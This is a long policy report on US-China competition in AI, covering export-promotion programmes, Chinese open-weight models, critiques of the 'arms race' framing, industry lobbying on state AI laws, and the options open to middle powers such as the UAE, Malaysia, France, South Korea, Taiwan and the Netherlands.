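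When the group began, the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use that reliance to apply pressure. The American programme raises the same worry, because dependence on American suppliers could give Washington the same means of coercion that dependence on Chinese ones could give Beijing. American officials can reply that allies trust the United States more than China, but each buyer has to judge for itself how Washington will behave.

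### China's version

China's leaders also want other countries to use their companies' AI. Chinese developers lack the chips to serve the whole world from their own data centres, so they give away models that customers can run elsewhere. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, made this approach part of national policy. In its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, it called for open-source projects with international influence and described AI as an international public good.

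Chinese open-weight models spread quickly because users need no contract, loan or export licence from China. Users also don't have to fear losing access, since nobody can recall the weights. But the models give China less power over users than a chip contract would. A company in Brazil or Kenya can run a Chinese model on Nvidia's chips in an American company's data centre, then replace it with another model next year. China gains familiarity, goodwill and some influence over technical habits, while much of the money goes to whoever owns the computers.

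Low prices such as DeepSeek's also attract paying customers, but a company can win market share this way and have little left to spend on its next model. Foreign sales are therefore less certain to speed up development at Chinese companies than Sacks's market-share test implies.

Hardware would give China a firmer hold on foreign customers, and Huawei is the company best placed to supply it. Huawei already sells telephone networks and cloud services in many countries, but by mid-2025 it had made little progress selling its AI chips abroad. In May of that year, shortly after the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of them. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls,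 told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that he expected most or all of them to go to customers in China.

If Kessler was right, American chip sales to third countries in 2025 took little business from Huawei, because it had few chips to sell them. Advocates of exports can reply that this was the best time to sell, because Huawei's output will grow and it will have more trouble winning over countries whose engineers have used Nvidia's software for years. This is a reasonable argument for selling early, but it is mostly about Huawei's future revenue.

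Chinese diplomacy presents all this as help for countries that others have left behind. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published there, promised support for countries of the Global South and called for more data centres and computing infrastructure. VOA reports that when asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

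Beijing does not leave exports entirely to its companies either. According to Stan, Chinese state media reported in October 2026 that the government had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax, another model developer, to take their models overseas. The government could also refuse such permission, so the safest Chinese product for foreign customers is a model they have already downloaded. Future versions carry a political risk much like that of American services.

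### Would the deals happen anyway?

Government support changes the race only if it changes what companies sell or how soon they sell it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. They want the administration to treat the programme as *economic statecraft*, the use of trade and finance for foreign-policy ends. If Microsoft would have won a contract without help, an official's introduction adds nothing to American influence, and a cheap federal loan mainly benefits the company or its customer.

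The rules include something close to the test that Winter-Levy and Tawil's criticism calls for. Commerce looks more favourably on proposals for markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and where American help could affect the choice. But this is a preference, not a requirement, and Commerce can apply it only loosely to pre-set consortia, because they need not name a buyer and nobody can tell whether support changed the outcome of a sale that hasn't happened yet.

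On-demand applications should make the test easier to apply, because each one concerns a known deal. Officials could ask which Chinese company had bid, what finance it had offered and whether private banks would lend to the buyer. They could also give less help to deals that looked likely to go ahead without it. But the applications don't have to cover the full stack, so they could include the ordinary sales that Winter-Levy and Tawil worry about.

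Public finance may change outcomes in poorer countries, because private lenders may refuse a 15-year data-centre loan over political risk that a government would accept, and a Chinese supplier may offer credit from China's state banks. The case for subsidising sales to rich Gulf states is much weaker, because they can pay for chips themselves and need only Washington's permission to buy them.

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, disputes Huang's claim that sales keep China dependent on American technology. He argues that China buys American chips and builds its own regardless. If he is right, selling to China gives its developers more compute now without persuading its government to give up on Huawei.

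Bremmer's reply answers only part of the case for exports. China has a large chip industry, a huge home market and leaders who see foreign chips as a danger to national security. Most countries lack such an industry and market and cannot build a competitor to Nvidia at a reasonable cost, so selling to them early is more likely to keep them as customers. Huang could also answer that American sales in China still bring in revenue and take some orders from Huawei, even if Beijing keeps supporting it. But the argument that exports create dependence is weakest for China, the one country the policy is meant to beat. The narrower version of the American programme, which sells to third countries but not to China, avoids much of this problem.

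### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's interests can differ widely from its government's, as Anthropic's relations with the US government showed in 2026, even though the term "national champion" suggests that they are the same.

Early that year, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

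Anthropic sued, and the first rulings differed. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the company was likely to show that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under another law, while it considered that case. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

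By November the same administration was reportedly planning to help Anthropic sell its models abroad. Foreign sales of Claude bring revenue to an American company and may keep customers away from Chinese models, whatever the Pentagon thinks of Anthropic's terms. The domestic dispute was over how much control Anthropic would keep over the government's own use of its models.

Companies on the planned list disagree about selling chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter controls, while Nvidia wants to sell there. Promoting exports to third countries lets Washington support both companies without settling that dispute. It also gives officials leverage, because they have discretion over licence reviews, introductions and referrals to lenders. A company that needs this help has a reason to avoid public quarrels with the government, including over how safely the government uses the company's models.

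## The case that the arms-race description is mistaken and harmful

Advocates of chip controls and advocates of exports agree that the United States is in a race with China but disagree about how to win it. Other writers reject the race description and make two claims, which need separate evidence. The first is that the description is false, because the two states want different things or because neither could win in any lasting way. The second is that talk of a race does damage by weakening safety rules, destroying trust and pushing China to compete harder.

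The arms-race description could be mistaken without being harmful, or the reverse. Announcing a real race may make it worse, while a false description does little harm until somebody acts on it. Better information about China could correct a false description, but if the race is real, governments would have to change what they do as well as how they describe it.

### How the criticism developed

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, as research groups competed for scarce talent and China announced ambitious national goals.

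By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Evidence that China competes hard in chips or robots does not refute this, because his claim is only about the race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also think Washington would not have loosened its chip controls so often if it were consistently racing.

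In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the word "race" because AI development, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. They argue that a leader could win for good only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival or disable it permanently, and that American officials should say so openly if that is their goal.

They also think that a leader who speeds up helps its followers speed up too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

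These examples show that ideas spread quickly, but a follower that waits for each demonstration still stays behind. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines as technologies in which leads have lasted for decades. Rivals need factories, capital and practical skill, as well as ideas, to copy them. Arbel and Tokson think AI spreads more easily, but developers train frontier models on chips that TSMC makes with ASML's machines. The argument that knowledge leaks is therefore stronger for methods than for compute.

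James Lewis makes a simpler objection in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank. He argues that nobody agrees on how to measure national success in AI, so an advocate can choose statistics to fit almost any story. He adds that AI is not a weapon and that dozens of private companies develop it for profit. He is right about the companies, but in an arms race rival states build up in response to each other, and they can do that with data centres as well as weapons.

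Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, replaces the single race with four types of competition:

- In a *simple race*, the first to reach a benchmark wins, but in AI such leads change hands almost monthly.
- In an *arms race*, rivals rely on secrecy and on denying technology to each other.
- In an *innovation race*, competitors play many rounds and several can win, as in robotics or clean energy.
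- In a *platform race*, which has no end, success depends on how many people build on a competitor's technology.

Graylin thinks the United States invests mainly in a simple race and an arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. He doubts that the best model brings much military advantage by itself. He cites reports that American forces planned their 2026 operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude because the Pentagon takes so long to certify new models.

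The four types show how two countries can compete hard while pursuing different goals. But a platform race is still a race, and it is close to the one David Sacks wants the United States to win. Graylin's argument therefore challenges one American strategy more than it challenges the idea that China is a rival. Part of his evidence is also doubtful. He writes that the gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to two or three months despite the chip controls, but 80,000 Hours puts it at about six and a half months.

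Graylin also compares the contest to a *stag hunt*, a version of the trust dilemma in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. He says the United States is chasing the stag (superintelligence) by itself, while China collects hares by putting existing AI to work. The comparison fails because a lone hunter can never catch the stag, while a single country might be able to build superintelligence. That possibility worries the people who want to preserve an American lead.

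In 2026, Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy continued the criticism with an anthology of essays, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*. But the critics are not all independent of each other. Much of the reporting in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* comes from a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both that paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh's solo work.

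### How talk of a race could start one

The most serious charge against the race description is that it could make itself true. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a feedback loop that can be broken into four steps:

1. American companies or officials announce a race whose winner will dominate the world.
2. China's leaders hear the announcement as well, and take it as a statement of American intent.
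3. They put more money and effort into AI so that nobody can dominate them.
4. American officials treat the Chinese effort as proof that the race was real, and speed up in turn.

Werner believes AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, but she objects to arms-race rhetoric because it gives them a reason to try harder. The rhetoric could also provoke the kind of preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear, such as a move against Taiwan to cut off the world's supply of advanced chips.

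In what international relations scholars call a *security dilemma*, one state takes a defensive measure, another sees it as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk creates such a dilemma where none need exist. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that officials may find it hard to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack. If they already believe they are in a race, they are more likely to assume an attack, and the speed of AI systems gives them less time to check.

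The Cold War may be a precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few intercontinental missiles. The United States built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and the Soviet Union built a comparable force within the decade. Historians still disagree about how far Soviet leaders were reacting to the American build-up.

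Most of the evidence for the loop in AI shows reactions to policy. Werner's examples of Chinese responses are export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion chip investment fund announced in May 2024, both of which followed American chip controls. China would probably have reacted to those controls in much the same way even if no American had described AI development as a race.

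The critics' claim that China is not racing to superintelligence is also in tension with their claim that talk of a race provokes one. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, so if such talk easily provoked the other side, China should be racing to superintelligence by now. The critics could answer that China has reacted by making itself less dependent on American chips, and that it would race to superintelligence later, once it had enough chips. That is possible, but it would mean that race talk provokes a race more slowly and weakly than the most alarming descriptions suggest.

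There is more direct evidence that the rhetoric affects safety and diplomacy. In an order to put AI into various military systems, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Hegseth used the race to justify accepting a safety risk, the harm that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about.

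The evidence on diplomacy is more anecdotal. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before an AI conference opened in Shanghai, and began it by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark cannot show how China's government reacted, and the two governments later agreed to talk about AI despite the rhetoric.

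### What China is trying to build

A government that wants the most capable AI system in the world should behave differently from one that wants AI in every factory and hospital. The table lists signs that could help an outsider tell them apart.

| Evidence | If the state wants the most capable system | If the state wants wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Official plans | Targets for AGI or for leading models | Targets for adoption in industry and public services |
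| Compute | Chips gathered in a few huge training projects | Chips spread among many companies and regions |
| Foreign chips | Buys the best it can get | Accepts weaker chips in order to build its own industry |
| Openness | Keeps methods and models secret | Lets companies publish their models |
| Laboratories | Directs top researchers towards one goal | Leaves companies to compete for customers |

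China's official plans mostly emphasise wide use of AI. In 2017 the State Council alarmed Washington by setting a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for attention to the development of AGI. Yet Transformer finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI Plus policy of August 2025, the most detailed statement of China's AI strategy. In that policy, the State Council sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

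The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. The Chinese term for AGI also has a more modest meaning, closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning agency, writing in the party newspaper People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that changed whole economies over decades.

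China's spending is harder to interpret. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. It also finds no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's compute, which any state project to build AGI the American way would need. But Chinese companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so their low spending may reflect these limits more than their ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on ever larger models would make little sense for such laboratories. They might pursue that strategy if they had more capital and chips.

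Beijing's treatment of American chips is better evidence, because there it had a choice. After Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy the chip. Graylin, writing in spring 2026, cites remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. A government that feared losing a race to AGI within two or three years would be unlikely to make its laboratories wait for better chips. Beijing apparently cared more about building a domestic chip industry, which suggests patience, though not a lack of ambition.

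Chinese companies have also spread their products widely. Graylin reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao passed 100 million daily users and that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. These figures are weak evidence of the state's aims, because American companies seek huge audiences too. Graylin thinks the companies published their models mainly for commercial reasons. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its technology. But there are some signs of secrecy. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

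Some Chinese laboratories do want to build the most capable systems, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a stage on the way to superintelligence. His company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

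Zhu has also asked the state for a programme on the scale of "two bombs, one satellite", the effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. There is little public sign that Beijing has agreed. A secret project is possible, but Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres are hard to hide, so outsiders would probably notice a project on the American scale.

The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrow claim about the Chinese state better than it supports the broader claim that China isn't racing at all. Beijing's public policy is mainly about adoption and self-reliance, but several Chinese companies have the same goals as OpenAI and Anthropic, with less money and fewer chips to pursue them.

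### The China argument in American lawmaking

American companies were asking for help against China long before ChatGPT. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors.

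The same argument came up repeatedly in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of those hearings, finds that industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values, and that several senators then did the same. One chief executive warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation.

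That warning is hard to reconcile with the more common claim that American rules would let a less regulated China win. Graylin points out that China regulates its AI industry heavily and that its government reviews models before companies release them. Many of the Chinese rules concern political content, so they may do little about the dangers that worry American safety advocates. But they still create work and delays for Chinese developers, who have nonetheless stayed close to the frontier.

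Some of the people who make the China argument profit from it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, calls the arms-race description "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. Others believe the argument. Werner finds that the early writings of Altman and Dario Amodei show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest.

Companies did not have to invent Washington's fear of AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general, and only later concentrated on China. Transformer reports that several of the people behind the 2022 chip controls came from research centres, and that one major funder of such centres was Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own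 main funder.

Opponents of state AI laws have used the China argument in their campaigns. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, so his veto is weak evidence that the China argument worked.

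Companies then appealed to the US government. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy in early 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that Google also described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on government policy.

The biggest campaign was for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives approved one in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology trade group's leader calling the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements aimed at voters included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, had said America should beat China by out-innovating it rather than adopting European-style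 rules.

Sponsors in the Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to try to save it, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz himself in the majority. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who proposed the removal, argued that states had to be able to protect children and artists until Congress passed its own laws. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done, but this vote is a clear exception.

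Senators could oppose the moratorium and still believe America is in an AI race with China, if they doubted that state safety laws would make America lose. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was among those who voted to remove the moratorium, and he has warned that if America falls behind China in AI it will fall behind "everywhere".

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again late in 2025, but congressional leaders left it out of the annual defence bill. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order instead, once more citing a race with America's adversaries. He could not repeal state laws by executive order, but he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. In June 2026 Ferguson wrote that the federal government had resisted state initiatives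 and "punted responsibility to Congress".

The states kept legislating. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 also passed despite the same argument.

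Companies may still have influenced what the laws contain. SB 53 demands less than SB 1047 would have because it relies on disclosure rather than compulsory testing. Anthropic supported SB 53, which made it harder for opponents to say that AI companies could not operate under such rules. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between the two bills came from fear of China and how much from ordinary objections to cost and liability.

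The China argument seems to have had more effect on federal spending and executive policy. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the defence suppliers Palantir and Scale AI were warning Congress about China and winning large contracts. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, and officials sometimes cite China to justify decisions they have already made. For example, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released R1, and David Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump right.

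### Why the rivalry may be real anyway

The best reply to the critics is that China's plans can change in a month, even if most of their evidence about its current plans is right. Data centres, power stations and a skilled engineering workforce take years to develop, and a government that spreads AI throughout its economy acquires much of what it would need for a later push towards AGI. Graylin, who describes Chinese AI as a fiercely competitive market, concedes that the state can still direct companies when it sees a vital national interest. The state has already pressed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

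A Chinese company could produce a breakthrough without any state plan, and the state could then take control of it. Graylin says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before the company became famous in January 2025. American officials can learn little about this possibility from evidence of Beijing's intentions, and more from companies' capabilities, which outsiders can partly test.

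The American and Chinese governments both speak openly of winning. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. The 2025 wording partly supports critics of the arms-race description, because the stated goal is industrial use, not superintelligence. But a country that led the world in military, industrial and scientific uses of AI would be a formidable rival even if its best model did not get the highest test scores.

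The critics can accept all this without giving up the rest of their argument. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may start racing if it comes to believe everyone else is. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but say officials should weigh it against other benefits, as they do when regulating medicines or cars.

There is also disagreement about how much warning the United States would get of a Chinese push towards AGI. If China needed years to gather enough chips, American officials could watch for the signs in the table and respond in time. But if automated research could open a decisive lead within months, waiting would be much more dangerous, and officials would have a stronger reason to act before China's intentions were clear.

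Even then, the reply justifies some policies better than others. Withholding chips limits what China could do if it later decided to race. Blocking a state safety law helps only if the law would slow American developers enough to matter. Publishing a required safety framework takes some staff time, but is unlikely to use up much of a six-month lead.

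## The choices open to states outside the leading pair

The debate about whether AI development is an arms race mostly concerns the United States and China, but neither country has everything it needs to develop and sell AI. The contest is *multipolar* in the sense that other governments can affect it by choosing whom to supply and whom to buy from.

| Resource | Main holders outside the leading pair | What weakens their bargaining position |
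|---|---|---|
| Capital | State-backed funds in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Developers can find other investors |
| Electricity and land for data centres | The Gulf states, Malaysia | The chips need American permission |
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands (ASML), Japan (Tokyo Electron) | ASML's machines contain American parts |
| Chip factories | Taiwan (TSMC), South Korea (Samsung, SK Hynix) | Both rely on American military support |
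| Customers | The European Union, India, Brazil and many others | They mostly buy separately |
| Rules for a large market | The European Union | Washington can retaliate through trade |

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle uses the term "middle powers" for every middle-income country and every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, except the United States and China, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). Their governments can align with one of the two as a supplier, deal with both, build models at home, pool resources, or bargain with something the two leaders need. Most combine several of these options.

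### Aligning with one supplier: the Gulf

The UAE has tied its AI plans to the United States. In May 2025 the two countries' presidents attended the unveiling of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the work with American partners. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, and its first 200 megawatts are expected to start in 2026 (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). The whole campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

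In July 2026 Washington gave the UAE unusually good access to chips. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced chips there without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries
- G42 and another Emirati company, Core42.

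According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government acts. To keep it, the two companies must become American or apply for a case-by-case review. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company involves.

The UAE offered a lot in return. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its own export controls, and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. G42 had also divested from Huawei, according to the political economist June Park, quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

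Saudi Arabia made a similar choice but got less secure terms. In 2025 the United States approved the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The UAE has since gained a standing legal status, while Saudi Arabia has a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. Park attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties with the United States and to American officials' greater confidence in Emirati enforcement.

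Gulf investors have also bought into the companies that depend on these chips. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing a role in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

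Gulf investors probably gain more goodwill than control from these investments. EnterpriseAM infers from Anthropic's stock-market filing that none of them owns 5 per cent or more of the company. The terms could also change with American politics. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business influenced the chip approvals.

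### Dealing with both: Malaysia

Malaysia has tried to make money from both sides. Its data centres contain American chips, and some of their customers are Chinese. Renting somebody else's chips was easier for Chinese companies than buying their own. They cannot avoid US controls by opening a Malaysian office and buying chips there, because the licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate (Wise, 2026, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*).

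Data centre and cloud computing projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Across all industries, American investors accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment, and Chinese and Singaporean investors for around RM38 billion each.

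Washington's chip rule of November 2026 made this position much harder to maintain. It exempted qualifying American companies from the new licence requirement, but gave data centres 90 days to get a licence if they sold large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply.

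Less than a week later, the United States blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities. Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise data centres not to host or serve them. The New York Times had reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" (The Business Times, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

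Malaysia gave way quickly because it cannot replace Nvidia's chips, but it may not lose much money. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to stay strong and shift towards American customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). They note that Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 GW of planned data centres, while American cloud companies face obstacles to building at home. Malaysia could keep most of its data-centre business but lose its freedom to serve both sides.

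A country that hosts data centres has one advantage in bargaining with Washington, because American officials need local help to find out who is using the chips. Many data centre operators rent out only space, power and cooling, and may not know who uses the machines. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry did not have details of operators' Chinese customers either. The ministry is now introducing disclosure rules for chips subject to US controls. A host country could offer to collect this information in return for easier licences, though Malaysia seems to have offered its help before securing anything in return.

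### Building models at home: France and South Korea

France has the best-known developer outside the leading pair. In 2018 a government-commissioned report warned that the country could become a "data colony" of the United States and China. In 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment and called it France's Stargate. Most of the money was to come from private and foreign investors, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the UAE.

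According to Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, the French developer Mistral asked Macron for help, and he called Nvidia's Jensen Huang to speed up a cloud-computing partnership. Macron later praised the deal for strengthening France's technological independence, although it depends on American chips. In September 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in a funding round that valued the company at €11.7 billion. If a French government worried about American models, it would have a European alternative in Mistral, but it would still need Nvidia to expand it.

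South Korea has run into the same difficulty. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build national models with state support. In January 2026 it dropped one of the strongest, Naver, partly because its model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Yet the ministry accepts dependence on foreign hardware. Nvidia announced plans in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. Nvidia also depends on South Korea, which makes much of the world's advanced memory, so the relationship is more equal than most.

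### Pooling resources

Few countries can afford a frontier developer alone, so some governments want to share the cost. The European Union has committed €20 billion to "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training models. It hopes they will help at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) reports that repeated delays had pushed the opening of bids to July 2026. He expects American cloud companies to keep dominating the European market because they spend so much more.

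Supporters of joint development disagree about what the states should build together. Some want a shared research laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre that 12 European states founded in 1954. Others prefer a company like Airbus, which European governments helped create to compete with American aircraft makers. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a more radical scheme called MAGIC, in which one international institution would develop the most advanced AI and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

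A European CERN or Airbus for AI could start without American or Chinese consent and, if it succeeded, would add another competitor. MAGIC would reduce the number of competitors, but it would fail unless both leading states joined. All three would require governments to agree on who hosts the computers and who gets priority when capacity is short. The Gulf states have not reached such an agreement, and each is still building its own infrastructure, although Yasir Atalan of the Washington think tank CSIS told EnterpriseAM that they will need to treat their investments as a shared regional project.

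### Using a chokepoint

Taiwan has the most valuable chokepoint. TSMC makes an estimated 92 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to Späth, and Samsung makes most of the rest. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding to build factories in Arizona, but the company's most advanced processes remain in Taiwan. Taiwan's factories are part of what Taiwanese call the "silicon shield", the world's need for Taiwanese chips, which they hope will deter China from invading and lead others to defend the island. Each advanced factory that opens abroad weakens this protection slightly, because it makes the world less dependent on Taiwan.

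The Netherlands controls an equally scarce product but has less freedom to use it. ASML's lithography machines contain important American components, so the US government could threaten to cut off those parts unless the Dutch government refused export licences for China. The Dutch could threaten to withhold machines from American chipmakers in turn, but they also rely on the United States for their security.

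A state also loses leverage when its customers look for substitutes. Japan has committed more than $16 billion to Rapidus, a start-up that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, partly to reduce its reliance on Taiwan. Späth reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have built a copy of the company's most advanced type of machine, though it was unclear in June 2026 whether it fully worked. Chokepoints are therefore more useful for giving others a reason to treat a country well than for cutting off supplies.

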